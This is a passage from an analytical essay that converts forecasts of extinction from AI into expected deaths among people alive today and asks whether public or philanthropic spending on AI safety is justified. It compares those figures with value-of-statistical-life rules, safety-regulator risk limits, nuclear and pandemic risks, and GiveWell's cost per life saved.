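Subtracting medians gives only an approximate answer, which is sometimes badly wrong. In an invented example, three forecasters put the risk by 2050 at 0%, 0.3% and 0.9%, and the risk by 2100, in the same order, at 1%, 0.4% and 0.9%. The medians are 0.3% and 0.9%, so subtracting them gives 0.6 percentage points of added risk after 2050. But the forecasters actually add 1, 0.1 and 0 points, so the median addition is 0.1. An exact split for the tournament would require the forecasters' individual answers.

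The calculation also spreads the risk evenly within each period, which matters most for the long one after 2050. Expected deaths under the superforecasters' estimate would be 23 million instead of 14 million if all the risk in that half-century came at the beginning, and 5 million if it all came at the end.

The correction would be smaller if people lived longer. The UN already assumes that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. If medicine progressed much faster, perhaps with the help of AI, more people alive today would survive to face the later risk, and each of them would have more years to lose. If nobody died of anything else before 2100, no correction would be needed, and expected deaths would return to about 32 million and 250 million, using today's population of 8.3 billion.

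Earlier development of powerful AI would have a similar effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so some of the risk they placed after 2050 probably belongs before it. Moving their entire 0.38% risk to between 2030 and 2050 would raise the expected deaths under their estimate from 16 million to 28 million.

None of these changes would double the superforecasters' total, and the choice of which forecasters to trust has a bigger effect. In Hadshar's table, the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave a median extinction risk of 0.002% by 2050 and 0.088% by 2100. By the same method, those figures imply fewer than 4 million expected deaths. The estimates from the five experts who did best on that measure imply about 12 million, still below the total for superforecasters as a whole.

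### An earlier attempt

Gregory Lewis published a similar calculation four years before the tournament, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He asked how much preventing extinction is worth to people with a "person-affecting" view, which holds that improving people's lives is good but creating extra happy people has little or no value. The present-person view is one version of this.

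Lewis began with 7.6 billion people, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose an average of 32.5 years, for a total of 247 billion life-years. Lewis then assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly at one in 10,000 each year, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.99%. Each year's spending would then save around 330,000 life-years. The estimated cost of saving one life-year ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

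(Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is probably higher because Lewis treated the inputs as uncertain, and the cases where the money achieves very little pull the average cost up.)

Using life expectancy at birth makes safety work look less valuable than it should, because that figure includes people who die young. Someone who has reached 38 can expect to live to nearly 79. On the population figures used above, if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose about 390 billion life-years rather than 247 billion.

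The even spread of risk has the opposite effect. Lewis valued a single year of protection in 2018 and warned that the result would be worse if the danger was lower then and higher later. The superforecasters expected that pattern, and their estimate for the years to 2030 works out at about one in eight million a year, several hundred times lower than Lewis's one in 10,000. On their figures, a programme that protected people only in the year the money was spent would be nearly worthless, though research done now could also make AI safer in 2060.

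Spending $1 billion a year from now until 2100 would cost about $74 billion. If, following Lewis's assumption, this removed a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI throughout that period, it would save about 4.2 million life-years on the tournament superforecasters' estimate and 50 million on the experts'. That is roughly $18,000 per life-year using the superforecasters' estimate and $1,500 using the experts'.

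These costs depend heavily on an untested assumption. Readers suggested much lower costs in the comments on the forum version of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. One supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk, which comes to $125 per life saved. Lewis's version also uses a hundredth, but the reader's starts with a higher risk and has a single payment reduce 50 years of risk instead of one, so the same $1 billion reduces the chance of extinction about a thousand times as much.

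Another commenter had worked on a model in which 10,000 researchers over ten years would lower the risk by one percentage point. At £50,000 per researcher per year, the cost came to about £2 per year of healthy life. In hindsight, the commenter thought the true cost should be at least ten to a hundred times higher.

Lewis also described a person-affecting view that counts everyone alive when the disaster comes, including people not yet born today. For example, a bomb with a thousand-year timer would still harm its victims. A commenter objected that small changes now will alter who is conceived later, so the view can't be about particular individuals. The calculation for this view uses the whole projected population in each period, which gives about 38 million expected deaths on the superforecasters' estimate and 290 million on the experts'. Both are above the simple totals because the UN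 expects the population to keep growing until the 2080s.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The figures so far count only extinction. Another of Lewis's commenters expected that including disasters with survivors could raise the value of preventing extinction about tenfold, because the same precautions often prevent both.

The tournament's forecasts imply a minimum for this extra loss. Subtracting each group's probability of extinction by 2100 from its probability of catastrophe leaves the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives, which is 1.75% for superforecasters and 9% for experts. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, so this adds at least 14 million expected deaths to the superforecasters' total and 72 million to the experts', before any correction for timing.

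Correcting for timing works as before, on the assumption that a catastrophe would kill the same share of every age group.

| Expected deaths among people alive now, millions | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, simple total | 30 | 240 |
| Survivable catastrophes at the minimum toll, simple total | 14 | 72 |
| Extinction, corrected for timing | 16 | 156 |
| Survivable catastrophes at the minimum toll, corrected for timing | 9 | 49 |
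| Corrected total | 25 | 205 |

The correction removes a smaller share of the deaths superforecasters expect from survivable catastrophes than of those they expect from extinction, because they expect survivable catastrophes sooner. They place 40% of the catastrophe risk before 2050, compared with 8% of the extinction risk. Including survivable catastrophes brings the ratio between the two groups' total expected deaths back down to about eight.

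A catastrophe could kill far more people than the minimum. If survivable catastrophes killed 17% of humanity on average, they would account for as many of the superforecasters' expected deaths as extinction does. For the experts, the average would have to be about 32%. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration clearly had larger disasters in mind. By the simple method, their 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity gives at least 48 million expected deaths, compared with only about 10 million from their 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe.

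A tenfold increase is still too high for AI. Even if every survivable catastrophe killed almost everyone, the superforecasters' corrected total would be less than seven times their figure for extinction alone, and the experts' about four times. The commenter's example was an engineered disease, for which the claim is much closer to the tournament's figures. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. At the minimum toll, expected deaths from survivable catastrophes would be about eight times those from extinction.

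In the 2026 LEAP survey, the superforecasters' median forecasts imply a more recent minimum of about 13 million expected deaths among people alive today, and the experts' imply about 27 million. These minimums assume that every catastrophe, including extinction, would kill only 10% of humanity.

Including catastrophes also changes how AI compares with nuclear weapons. In the tournament, superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. But they gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, nearly twice their figure for AI, and expected more of that risk to come early. With the same minimum toll and correction for timing, their forecasts imply about 25 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons among people alive now, almost exactly the same as from AI.

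## Does the lower estimate justify large public spending on AI safety?

A government can turn an estimate of expected deaths into a budget by deciding how much it will spend to prevent each death. Governments already do this for roads and chemical plants, and several researchers have applied the same method to extinction from AI.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, the value is $10 million, because together they would pay that much to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that researchers estimate the value either by asking people what they would pay or by observing what they do, such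 as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes. Most work on AI uses about $10 million, and switching to the official figure would raise the results by 42%.

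The break-even rule follows directly. A safety programme is worth its cost if it costs no more than

value of a statistical life × people covered × cut in each person's risk of death.

The cut is in percentage points, so a programme that removes a tenth of a 0.38% risk gets credit for 0.038 points.

Not every agency still uses the method. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on lives saved by its rules on two air pollutants, because it considered its past valuations too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the American system, told Carrier Management (2026) that abandoning such figures would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation. Officials who find the evidence on air pollution too uncertain are unlikely to accept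 a forecast about AI in 2100.

### Charles Jones's case for spending heavily

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) first compares AI risk with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Americans cut back their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be worth making. Jones concedes that few people think 4% was the ideal amount, and relies more on a calculation using the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

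That sum would buy complete safety, which may not be for sale. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical 40-year-old American gives up some consumption now for a better chance of surviving. If *m* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

*δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)ᵐ].

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that removable share that spending one year of GDP would eliminate. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, sets both *φ* and *ξ* at one half, and gives no weight to future generations.

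With those assumptions, optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It falls to zero if the starting risk is 0.1%, or if spending works only a fifth as well as in the main case.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from five to 20 years. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Allowing for risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. Jones concludes from these results that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases,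 even for people who care only about themselves.

The "most cases" result depends on the range of risks simulated. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, and only 1.5% of the simulated risks are that low. AI experts put it at 1.1%, which is close to the middle of the range. With a 20-year period and Jones's other main assumptions, optimal spending under the equation is about 11% of GDP a year at a 1.1% risk and zero at 0.03%. The equation doesn't work for the 2100 estimates, because it assumes that a typical American has only 40 years left to live.

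Jones's model also seems to count the benefits of ten years of spending against the cost of only one, and Jones used the same equations in slides from July 2025. In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The recommended programme therefore costs about four times what it is worth on Jones's own valuation. With all ten years of costs included, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because the first 1% of a year's GDP costs each person $850 and reduces the risk by an amount worth about $350.

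This undermines the percentages of GDP, but not the simpler point that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, and would pay for itself if it removed 8.5% of a 1% risk. Jones's assumptions imply that it would remove about 3.3%. But both *φ* and *ξ* are guesses, and the slides list the effectiveness of such spending as an open question. If safety work is three times as effective as Jones assumes, the 1% recommendation is right for a 1% risk.

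### The same rule at 0.38%

If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 0.38% extinction risk is worth $38,000 to each American. But that risk is spread over about 75 years, so eliminating it justifies spending only about $500 per person a year, or 0.6% of income per head. If the spending removes a tenth of the risk, the justified amount falls to about $50 per person a year.

| Forecast of extinction from AI | Worth of removing it all, per American | Per year | Share of GDP per head | Share if spending removes a tenth | US total if spending removes a tenth |
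|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | $38,000 | $500 | 0.6% | 0.06% | $17 billion a year |
| AI experts, by 2100 | $300,000 | $4,000 | 4.7% | 0.47% | $136 billion a year |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | $3,000 | $125 | 0.15% | 0.015% | $4 billion a year |
| AI experts, by 2050 | $110,000 | $4,600 | 5.4% | 0.54% | $156 billion a year |

Spending 1% of GDP a year until 2100 would not be worthwhile on the lower estimate, even if it eliminated the risk of extinction. On the higher estimate, it would have to remove about a fifth of that risk to be worthwhile.

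The superforecasters' 0.38% risk covers most of a century, whereas Covid killed most of its victims within about three years. So although 0.38% is close to Covid's 0.3%, and matches Jones's figure of 1.3 million American deaths out of 340 million people, it doesn't show that superforecasters think AI deserves a pandemic-sized response. A 0.3% risk of dying in one year is about 60 times as large per year as a 0.38% risk spread over 75 years. If a 0.3% risk justified losing 4% of GDP once, a 0.38% risk would justify losing about 5% once, which is less than 0.07% a year over 75 years.

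The table leaves out the previous section's correction for ordinary deaths, which cuts the average living person's chance of being killed from 0.38% to about 0.19% on the superforecasters' figures, and from 3% to about 1.9% on the experts'. (Those averages are for the world. Americans are older, so their chances are somewhat lower.)

### Discounting

Government economists also give less weight to later benefits. They divide a benefit by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until it arrives. The usual reasons are that money not spent today could earn a return and that people prefer to get good things sooner. Shulman and Thornley report that the Environmental Protection Agency has used rates of 2% and 3%, and that the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to try 3% and 7%. Preventing a death in 2100 counts about 11% as much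 as preventing one now at a 3% rate, and less than 1% as much at 7%.

This matters more for the lower estimate, since 92% of the superforecasters' risk comes after 2050. The figures below spread each group's risk evenly between the tournament's dates.

| Yearly discount rate | Removing the superforecasters' 0.38%, per American | Removing the experts' 3%, per American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $38,000 | $300,000 | 8 |
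| 2% | $16,000 | $159,000 | 10 |
| 3% | $11,000 | $123,000 | 11 |
| 7% | $3,200 | $58,000 | 18 |

Discounting changes the justified annual budget less than might be expected, because it reduces the value of future costs as well as future benefits. At a 3% discount rate, a constant yearly payment until 2100 is worthwhile up to about $370 per person on the lower estimate, compared with $500 without discounting. On the higher estimate, the maximum worthwhile payment rises slightly, from $4,000 to $4,100, because more than a third of the benefit comes before 2050 and most of the payments come after.

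Counting only people alive now and discounting at 3% lowers the worthwhile payment to about $230 per person a year on the lower estimate and $3,100 on the higher one. For the United States, that totals $77 billion and just over $1 trillion a year to remove the entire risk, or about $8 billion and $106 billion to remove a tenth of it. Including catastrophes that leave survivors would raise the superforecasters' figures by at least half. These sums also hold the value of a life at $10 million until 2100. Allowing for rising incomes would increase them further, since richer people pay more to stay alive.

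### A package for three dangers

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more about catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think a democracy can't adopt the strong longtermist view, because voters would not accept extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in extinction risk, but that voters can accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is largely based on what they themselves would pay.

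The risks come from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

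Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package that includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate its total cost at $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect the package to cut the risk of a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their argument for this figure is an appeal to plausibility. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours.

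Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, and about 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The package passes a cost-benefit test even on these unfavorable assumptions. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

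Ord's 10% estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' figure, so the cost-benefit case needs to be recalculated with the lower number. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Under their harsh assumptions, the benefits cover that cost if the spending lowers the chance of extinction during the decade by about one in 117,000. The superforecasters' figures imply about a one in 11,000 chance of extinction from AI over the next ten years, so the spending would have to remove 9% of that risk. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, it would have to remove just under 4%. Including AI catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity lowers these shares to about 3% and 1%. With the experts' figures for extinction alone, removing a quarter of 1% of the risk would be enough, even under the harsh assumptions.

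For comparison, Shulman and Thornley's whole package removes about 5% of the total risk. If AI safety work removes the same proportion of the risk from AI, the superforecasters' figures justify the $10 billion under all but the least favorable assumptions. They would justify more if research done this decade also made AI safer after 2050, a benefit the calculation does not include.

A forum post had already combined the two sources across all the tournament's risks. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the superforecasters' numbers, $7 million a life and a 3% discount rate. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives these values to the US government for removing one hundredth of each risk:

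| Removing a hundredth of the risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | $0.02 billion | $3.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Catastrophe from AI | $0.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | $9.7 billion | $21 billion | $11 billion |

According to the post, nobody has checked its calculations, but the AI figures do follow from the stated assumptions. The post overstates the value of safety work on the present-person view by counting everyone expected to be alive in 2100, and understates it by placing every death at the end of the period. Counting only people alive now and spreading the risk over the period raises the $10.5 billion figure to about $16 billion.

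On the superforecasters' forecasts, removing a hundredth of the nuclear risk up to 2050 is worth more than twice as much as removing a hundredth of the AI risk (last row). A minister who accepts these forecasts would therefore not automatically put AI safety first.

### Ord's objections

Ord replied to an early version of Shulman and Thornley's argument by saying that the benefits wouldn't justify the cost for most countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would bring Britain a twenty-fifth of the benefit. On the harsh assumptions, each pound would buy about six pence of benefit. Even for the United States, an average benefit only 1.6 times the cost suggests that the less effective parts of the package would fail a cost-benefit test if officials assessed them separately. Ord added that cost-benefit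 analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions based on speculative estimates, and that such analysis has little influence on voters.

Thornley replied that the calculation had deliberately used the worst plausible value for almost every input. This exchange led to the less cautious version, in which the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. That answers the point about the United States reasonably well, but it only partly answers the one about Britain, where benefits 25 times smaller would still fall a little short of the cost. Thornley also said that small countries could share the cost. Ord accepted that this might help but noted that international agreements are hard to reach.

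Ord also denied that longtermists would demand extreme sacrifices, and has suggested spending 1% of world output on all existential risks as a possible long-run target. Spending that much on AI alone would be more than the superforecasters' estimate can justify on the present-person view.

### Would a safety regulator accept the risk?

Some regulators set a ceiling on risk before they compare costs and benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the limits used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). When an activity exposes the public to danger for the good of society, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the people responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

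| Average yearly risk of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| To 2100 overall | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 2,500 |

Overall, the experts' risk estimate is four times the limit and the superforecasters' is half the limit. On the experts' figures, HSE's rule would forbid developing AI in its expected form unless someone made it safer or there were exceptional reasons to continue. On the superforecasters' figures, the risk is broadly acceptable until 2030, then tolerable, and close to the limit after 2050.

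HSE calls these limits guidelines and says they rarely decide a case, because society usually objects to a danger before it reaches them. The limits apply to an individual's risk of death, and HSE treats accidents that kill many people separately. It also accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Human extinction is surely one of these, so a probability below 1 in 10,000 is a weak reason to accept the risk.

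For risks in the middle category, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, required operators of major chemical sites to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For risks near the limit, it mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit. By that standard, even the lower estimate would justify spending several times the break-even amount. But HSE applies this test to the company that creates the danger, so AI developers would pay rather than taxpayers.

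### What governments spend now

Published figures for government spending on AI safety are small and incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems and studies how to make them safer, reports more than £15 million in grants on top of its in-house research. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* describes a £15 million alignment programme with Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's AI safety institute. Much of this is probably the same money. By contrast, the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* announces £1.6 billion over four years for AI research and development of all kinds.

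HSE's withdrawn guidance valued a prevented death at £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, with the same corrections for timing and a 3% discount rate, the lower estimate makes removing a tenth of the risk worth about £250 million a year to Britain. Spending £15 million a year would break even if it removed about 0.6% of the risk. Even that reduction may be hard to achieve, because the risk comes from AI developed anywhere in the world and most leading AI companies are outside Britain.

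Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) says that Congress and the president have since reduced spending on AI risk while maintaining the asteroid defence budget.

Chevalier uses spending on asteroids to estimate how much Americans will pay to avoid extinction. The United States spent at most about $3 billion on a programme that, by a rough guess, halved the risk from asteroids. Over ten years, this lowered each American's chance of death by about 12 in a million, or about 4,000 fewer expected deaths. That is around $750,000 per life, a tenth of the value that Jones's method would use. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find such small probabilities hard to judge.

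I doubt that $750,000 is a good measure of what people would pay. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have paid more for the same protection, so the price doesn't show the most they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The $750,000 figure is an upper limit only if more money would have bought proportionately more safety, as Chevalier assumes. Even at a tenth of the usual value of a life, the lower estimate implies that removing a tenth of the AI risk would be worth about $800 million a year to the United States, 40 times those $20 million in grants.

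Chevalier's other objection, that other countries can leave the spending to Washington, is harder to answer. A country that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, but it can't keep protection from extinction to itself. And if the United States restrained its own AI companies, some other countries might take the opportunity to build riskier systems. This is a reason to share the cost, and it means one country's money may remove less of the risk than the same money spent as part of an international agreement.

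The case for spending also depends on whether money can reduce the risk. The economist Joshua Gans thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that AI's economic value rules this out. If he is right, a large research budget would achieve little, whichever group's estimate is used. If research does help, a US programme costing $1 billion a year would have to remove about 1.3% of the risk to break even on the lower estimate, and about 0.1% on the higher one.

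On the superforecasters' figures, spending a few billion dollars a year on AI safety is easy to defend if it removes a few per cent of the extinction risk. That would be large public spending by current standards. Jones recommends roughly a hundred times as much, 1% of GDP, which for the United States would be about $290 billion a year.

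## At the lower estimate, is AI safety a better use of money than saving lives in other ways?

A few billion dollars a year for AI safety can look cheap to the American government, which values each prevented death at $10 million or more, but a private donor can save a life for far less. GiveWell (2021), which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, publishes the average cost of saving a life through each of its top charities. It last updated the figures in November 2025, using grants from 2022 to 2024.

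| Programme | Cost per life saved | Cost of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | $2 per child |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | $7 per child |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | $146 per extra infant vaccinated |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 | $6 per net |

Nets are cheap, but most people who get one would have survived without it, so it takes about 900 nets to save a life.

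A donor can save a life in other ways for about $5,000, while an American agency would pay $10 million, or 2,000 times as much. But the donor counts everyone in the world, about 24 times as many people as live in the United States. A dollar spent on AI safety therefore has to reduce extinction risk by more than 80 times as much to meet the donor's standard as to meet the agency's.

### The donor's break-even

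Suppose AI is expected to kill *D* people, and a programme costing *C* removes a share *f* of that risk. The programme saves *f* × *D* lives on average, so it is a better buy than GiveWell's charities only if

*C* ÷ (*f* × *D*) < $5,000.

A programme that removes one hundredth of the risk would save 300,000 lives on the lower estimate, with 30 million expected deaths, and be worth up to $1.5 billion. On the higher estimate, with 240 million expected deaths, it would be worth up to $12 billion. Leaving out people who would already have died of something else lowers these limits to $0.8 billion and $7.8 billion. Then adding catastrophes that leave survivors, at the minimum death toll, raises them to about $1.25 billion and $10 billion.

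GiveWell directed $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024, and expects that money to save about 340,000 lives. On the superforecasters' estimate, reducing the extinction risk from AI by a hundredth would save slightly fewer lives, even before correcting for timing.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes the test harder still for AI safety, because health charities save many young children, who have most of their lives ahead of them. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, will now fund health programmes that add a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. At that price, removing a hundredth of the AI risk is worth about $420 million on the lower estimate and $5 billion on the higher one.

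Two programmes with the same expected value can also feel very different to a donor. Spending $1.5 billion on bed nets and medicine would save hundreds of thousands of people. Removing a hundredth of a 0.38% extinction risk has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of preventing extinction, and otherwise saves no one. A donor who wants to be confident of having helped someone will prefer the nets, but that confidence doesn't raise the expected number of lives saved.

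Saving lives in other ways is getting more expensive, because funders pay for the cheapest ways first. In an invented example from GiveWell, the first $1 million spent on malaria nets saves lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves them at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

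This has started to happen. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the foundation was raising the allocation from $175 million and halving its standard for health grants, which had been a year of healthy life for every $50. GiveWell has also lowered its threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, where the benchmark is the good done by giving cash to people in extreme poverty.

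If saving a life in other ways costs twice as much, a given cut in AI risk is worth twice as much to the donor. But donors still have plenty of other ways to save lives. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and about seven-eighths of those deaths would not happen if death rates there matched those in rich countries. Most programmes GiveWell supports are also well above its new threshold. A donor can therefore expect to pay somewhat more than $5,000 per life saved in future, but nothing close to $10 million.

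### What would a billion dollars do to the risk?

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of money reduces the risk of extinction from AI. Health funders have much better evidence. In one large randomised trial, for example, giving children the antibiotic azithromycin reduced child mortality by about 14%. GiveWell has also begun to check how past grants turned out, usually two or three years later.

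GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. They depend on judgments such as whether a programme will work as well in a new place as it did in a trial. In March 2024, GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medicine programme, expecting to save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo, a much smaller difference than that between guesses about AI safety.

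The table below applies some of the guesses described earlier to the two groups' forecasts. It counts only people alive now and corrects for deaths from other causes.

| Assumed effect of the money | Cost per life, superforecasters | Cost per life, AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion removes 1% of the risk to 2100 | $6,300 | $640 |
| $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk to 2100 | $63,000 | $6,400 |
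| $10 billion removes 5% of the risk over the next decade only | $280,000 | $7,700 |
| $74 billion removes 1% of the risk to 2100 | $460,000 | $47,000 |

The first row uses an assumption from a reader's comment on Gregory Lewis's essay, and in the second the money is ten times less effective. In the third, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley would allow for AI removes the same proportion of risk as they expect their whole package to remove. The last row extends Lewis's own assumption of $1 billion a year over the rest of the century.

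On the superforecasters' estimate, AI safety costs more per life saved than GiveWell's charities in every row. The gap is small in the top row, and including catastrophes that leave survivors would lower the cost there to $4,000 per life, slightly less than the charities' cost. On the experts' estimate, AI safety costs much less than the charities in the top row, but slightly more if the money is ten times less effective. A donor can therefore accept the experts' 3% and still reasonably choose malaria nets.

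Pooling the forecasts gives an answer in between. For someone who trusts the superforecasters four times as much as the experts, spending $1 billion to remove 1% of the risk saves lives at about $2,300 each. If the money removes 0.1%, the cost is $23,000 per life. The case for giving to AI safety then depends on whether the donor believes the optimistic guess of 1%.

The cost per life also depends heavily on how long the benefits last. If the $10 billion in the third row removed 5% of the risk until 2100, instead of for one decade, the cost would fall to $12,500 per life on the lower estimate and $1,300 on the higher one. Research could have lasting benefits if later developers build on it, but it could also become useless within a few years if AI systems change too much.

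Some AI safety spending might increase the risk. A method that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, which could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. If a donor thinks a project is equally likely to work as hoped or to have no effect, its estimated cost per life saved doubles, and it rises further if the project might do harm.

The comparison is unfair to AI safety in one respect. GiveWell's figures are for programmes chosen after a long search for the best ones, while the guesses in the table are for AI safety spending in general. A donor who could identify unusually good safety projects might do far better than those guesses. But such projects are hard to identify, since no trial can show that a project has made extinction less likely.

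### AI, nuclear war and pandemics

Donors who want to prevent global disasters have options besides AI safety. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for several causes, as reported by Hadshar. The last column covers extinction and catastrophes that leave survivors, and is calculated at the minimum toll with no correction for timing.

| Cause | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Minimum expected deaths |
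|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 44 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 37 million |
| Natural and engineered diseases | 0.012% | Not asked | Not asked | 1.8% | 15 million |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.7 million |

(The organisers asked about diseases only in the survey after the tournament, because funders worried that participants might spread dangerous information.)

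Hadshar describes extinction from AI as roughly ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, but the median forecasts put it at about five times as likely by 2100 and three times as likely by 2050. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030.

AI looks like a much bigger problem than nuclear war when judged only by the risk of extinction, but a smaller one when judged by the risk of catastrophe. Someone counting deaths among people alive today needs both measures, because a nuclear war that killed a billion of them would be an enormous loss even if the survivors rebuilt everything.

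Expected deaths combine the two and put AI only slightly ahead of nuclear weapons, and that lead disappears after correcting for timing. The lead also depends on assuming that catastrophes with survivors kill only the minimum number of people. If they killed more than about 14% of humanity on average, nuclear weapons would be ahead even without the correction.

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimates therefore has little reason, from the size of the risks alone, to choose AI over nuclear weapons. But by the same method, the AI experts' estimates imply at least 312 million expected deaths from AI, about eight times the superforecasters' total for nuclear weapons.

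A donor would also want to know how much others already spend on each risk, since the cheapest ways to reduce it may already have funding. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* found no good data on this spending.

### How the forecasters would divide the money

The organisers asked tournament participants how they would divide resources among these risks, once when they joined and again afterwards. The three questions covered an additional $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers who could work effectively in many fields, and $50 billion in a world where no government, charity or private person was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes.

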